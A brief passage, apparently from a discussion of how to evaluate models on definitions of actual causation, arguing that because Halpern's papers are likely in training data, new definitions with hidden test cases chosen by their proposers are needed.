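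The definition of an actual cause would allow a comparison with Halpern's repair, but Halpern's papers are probably in the models' training data. Some of the definitions should therefore be new, and the people who propose these definitions should choose the hidden test cases.
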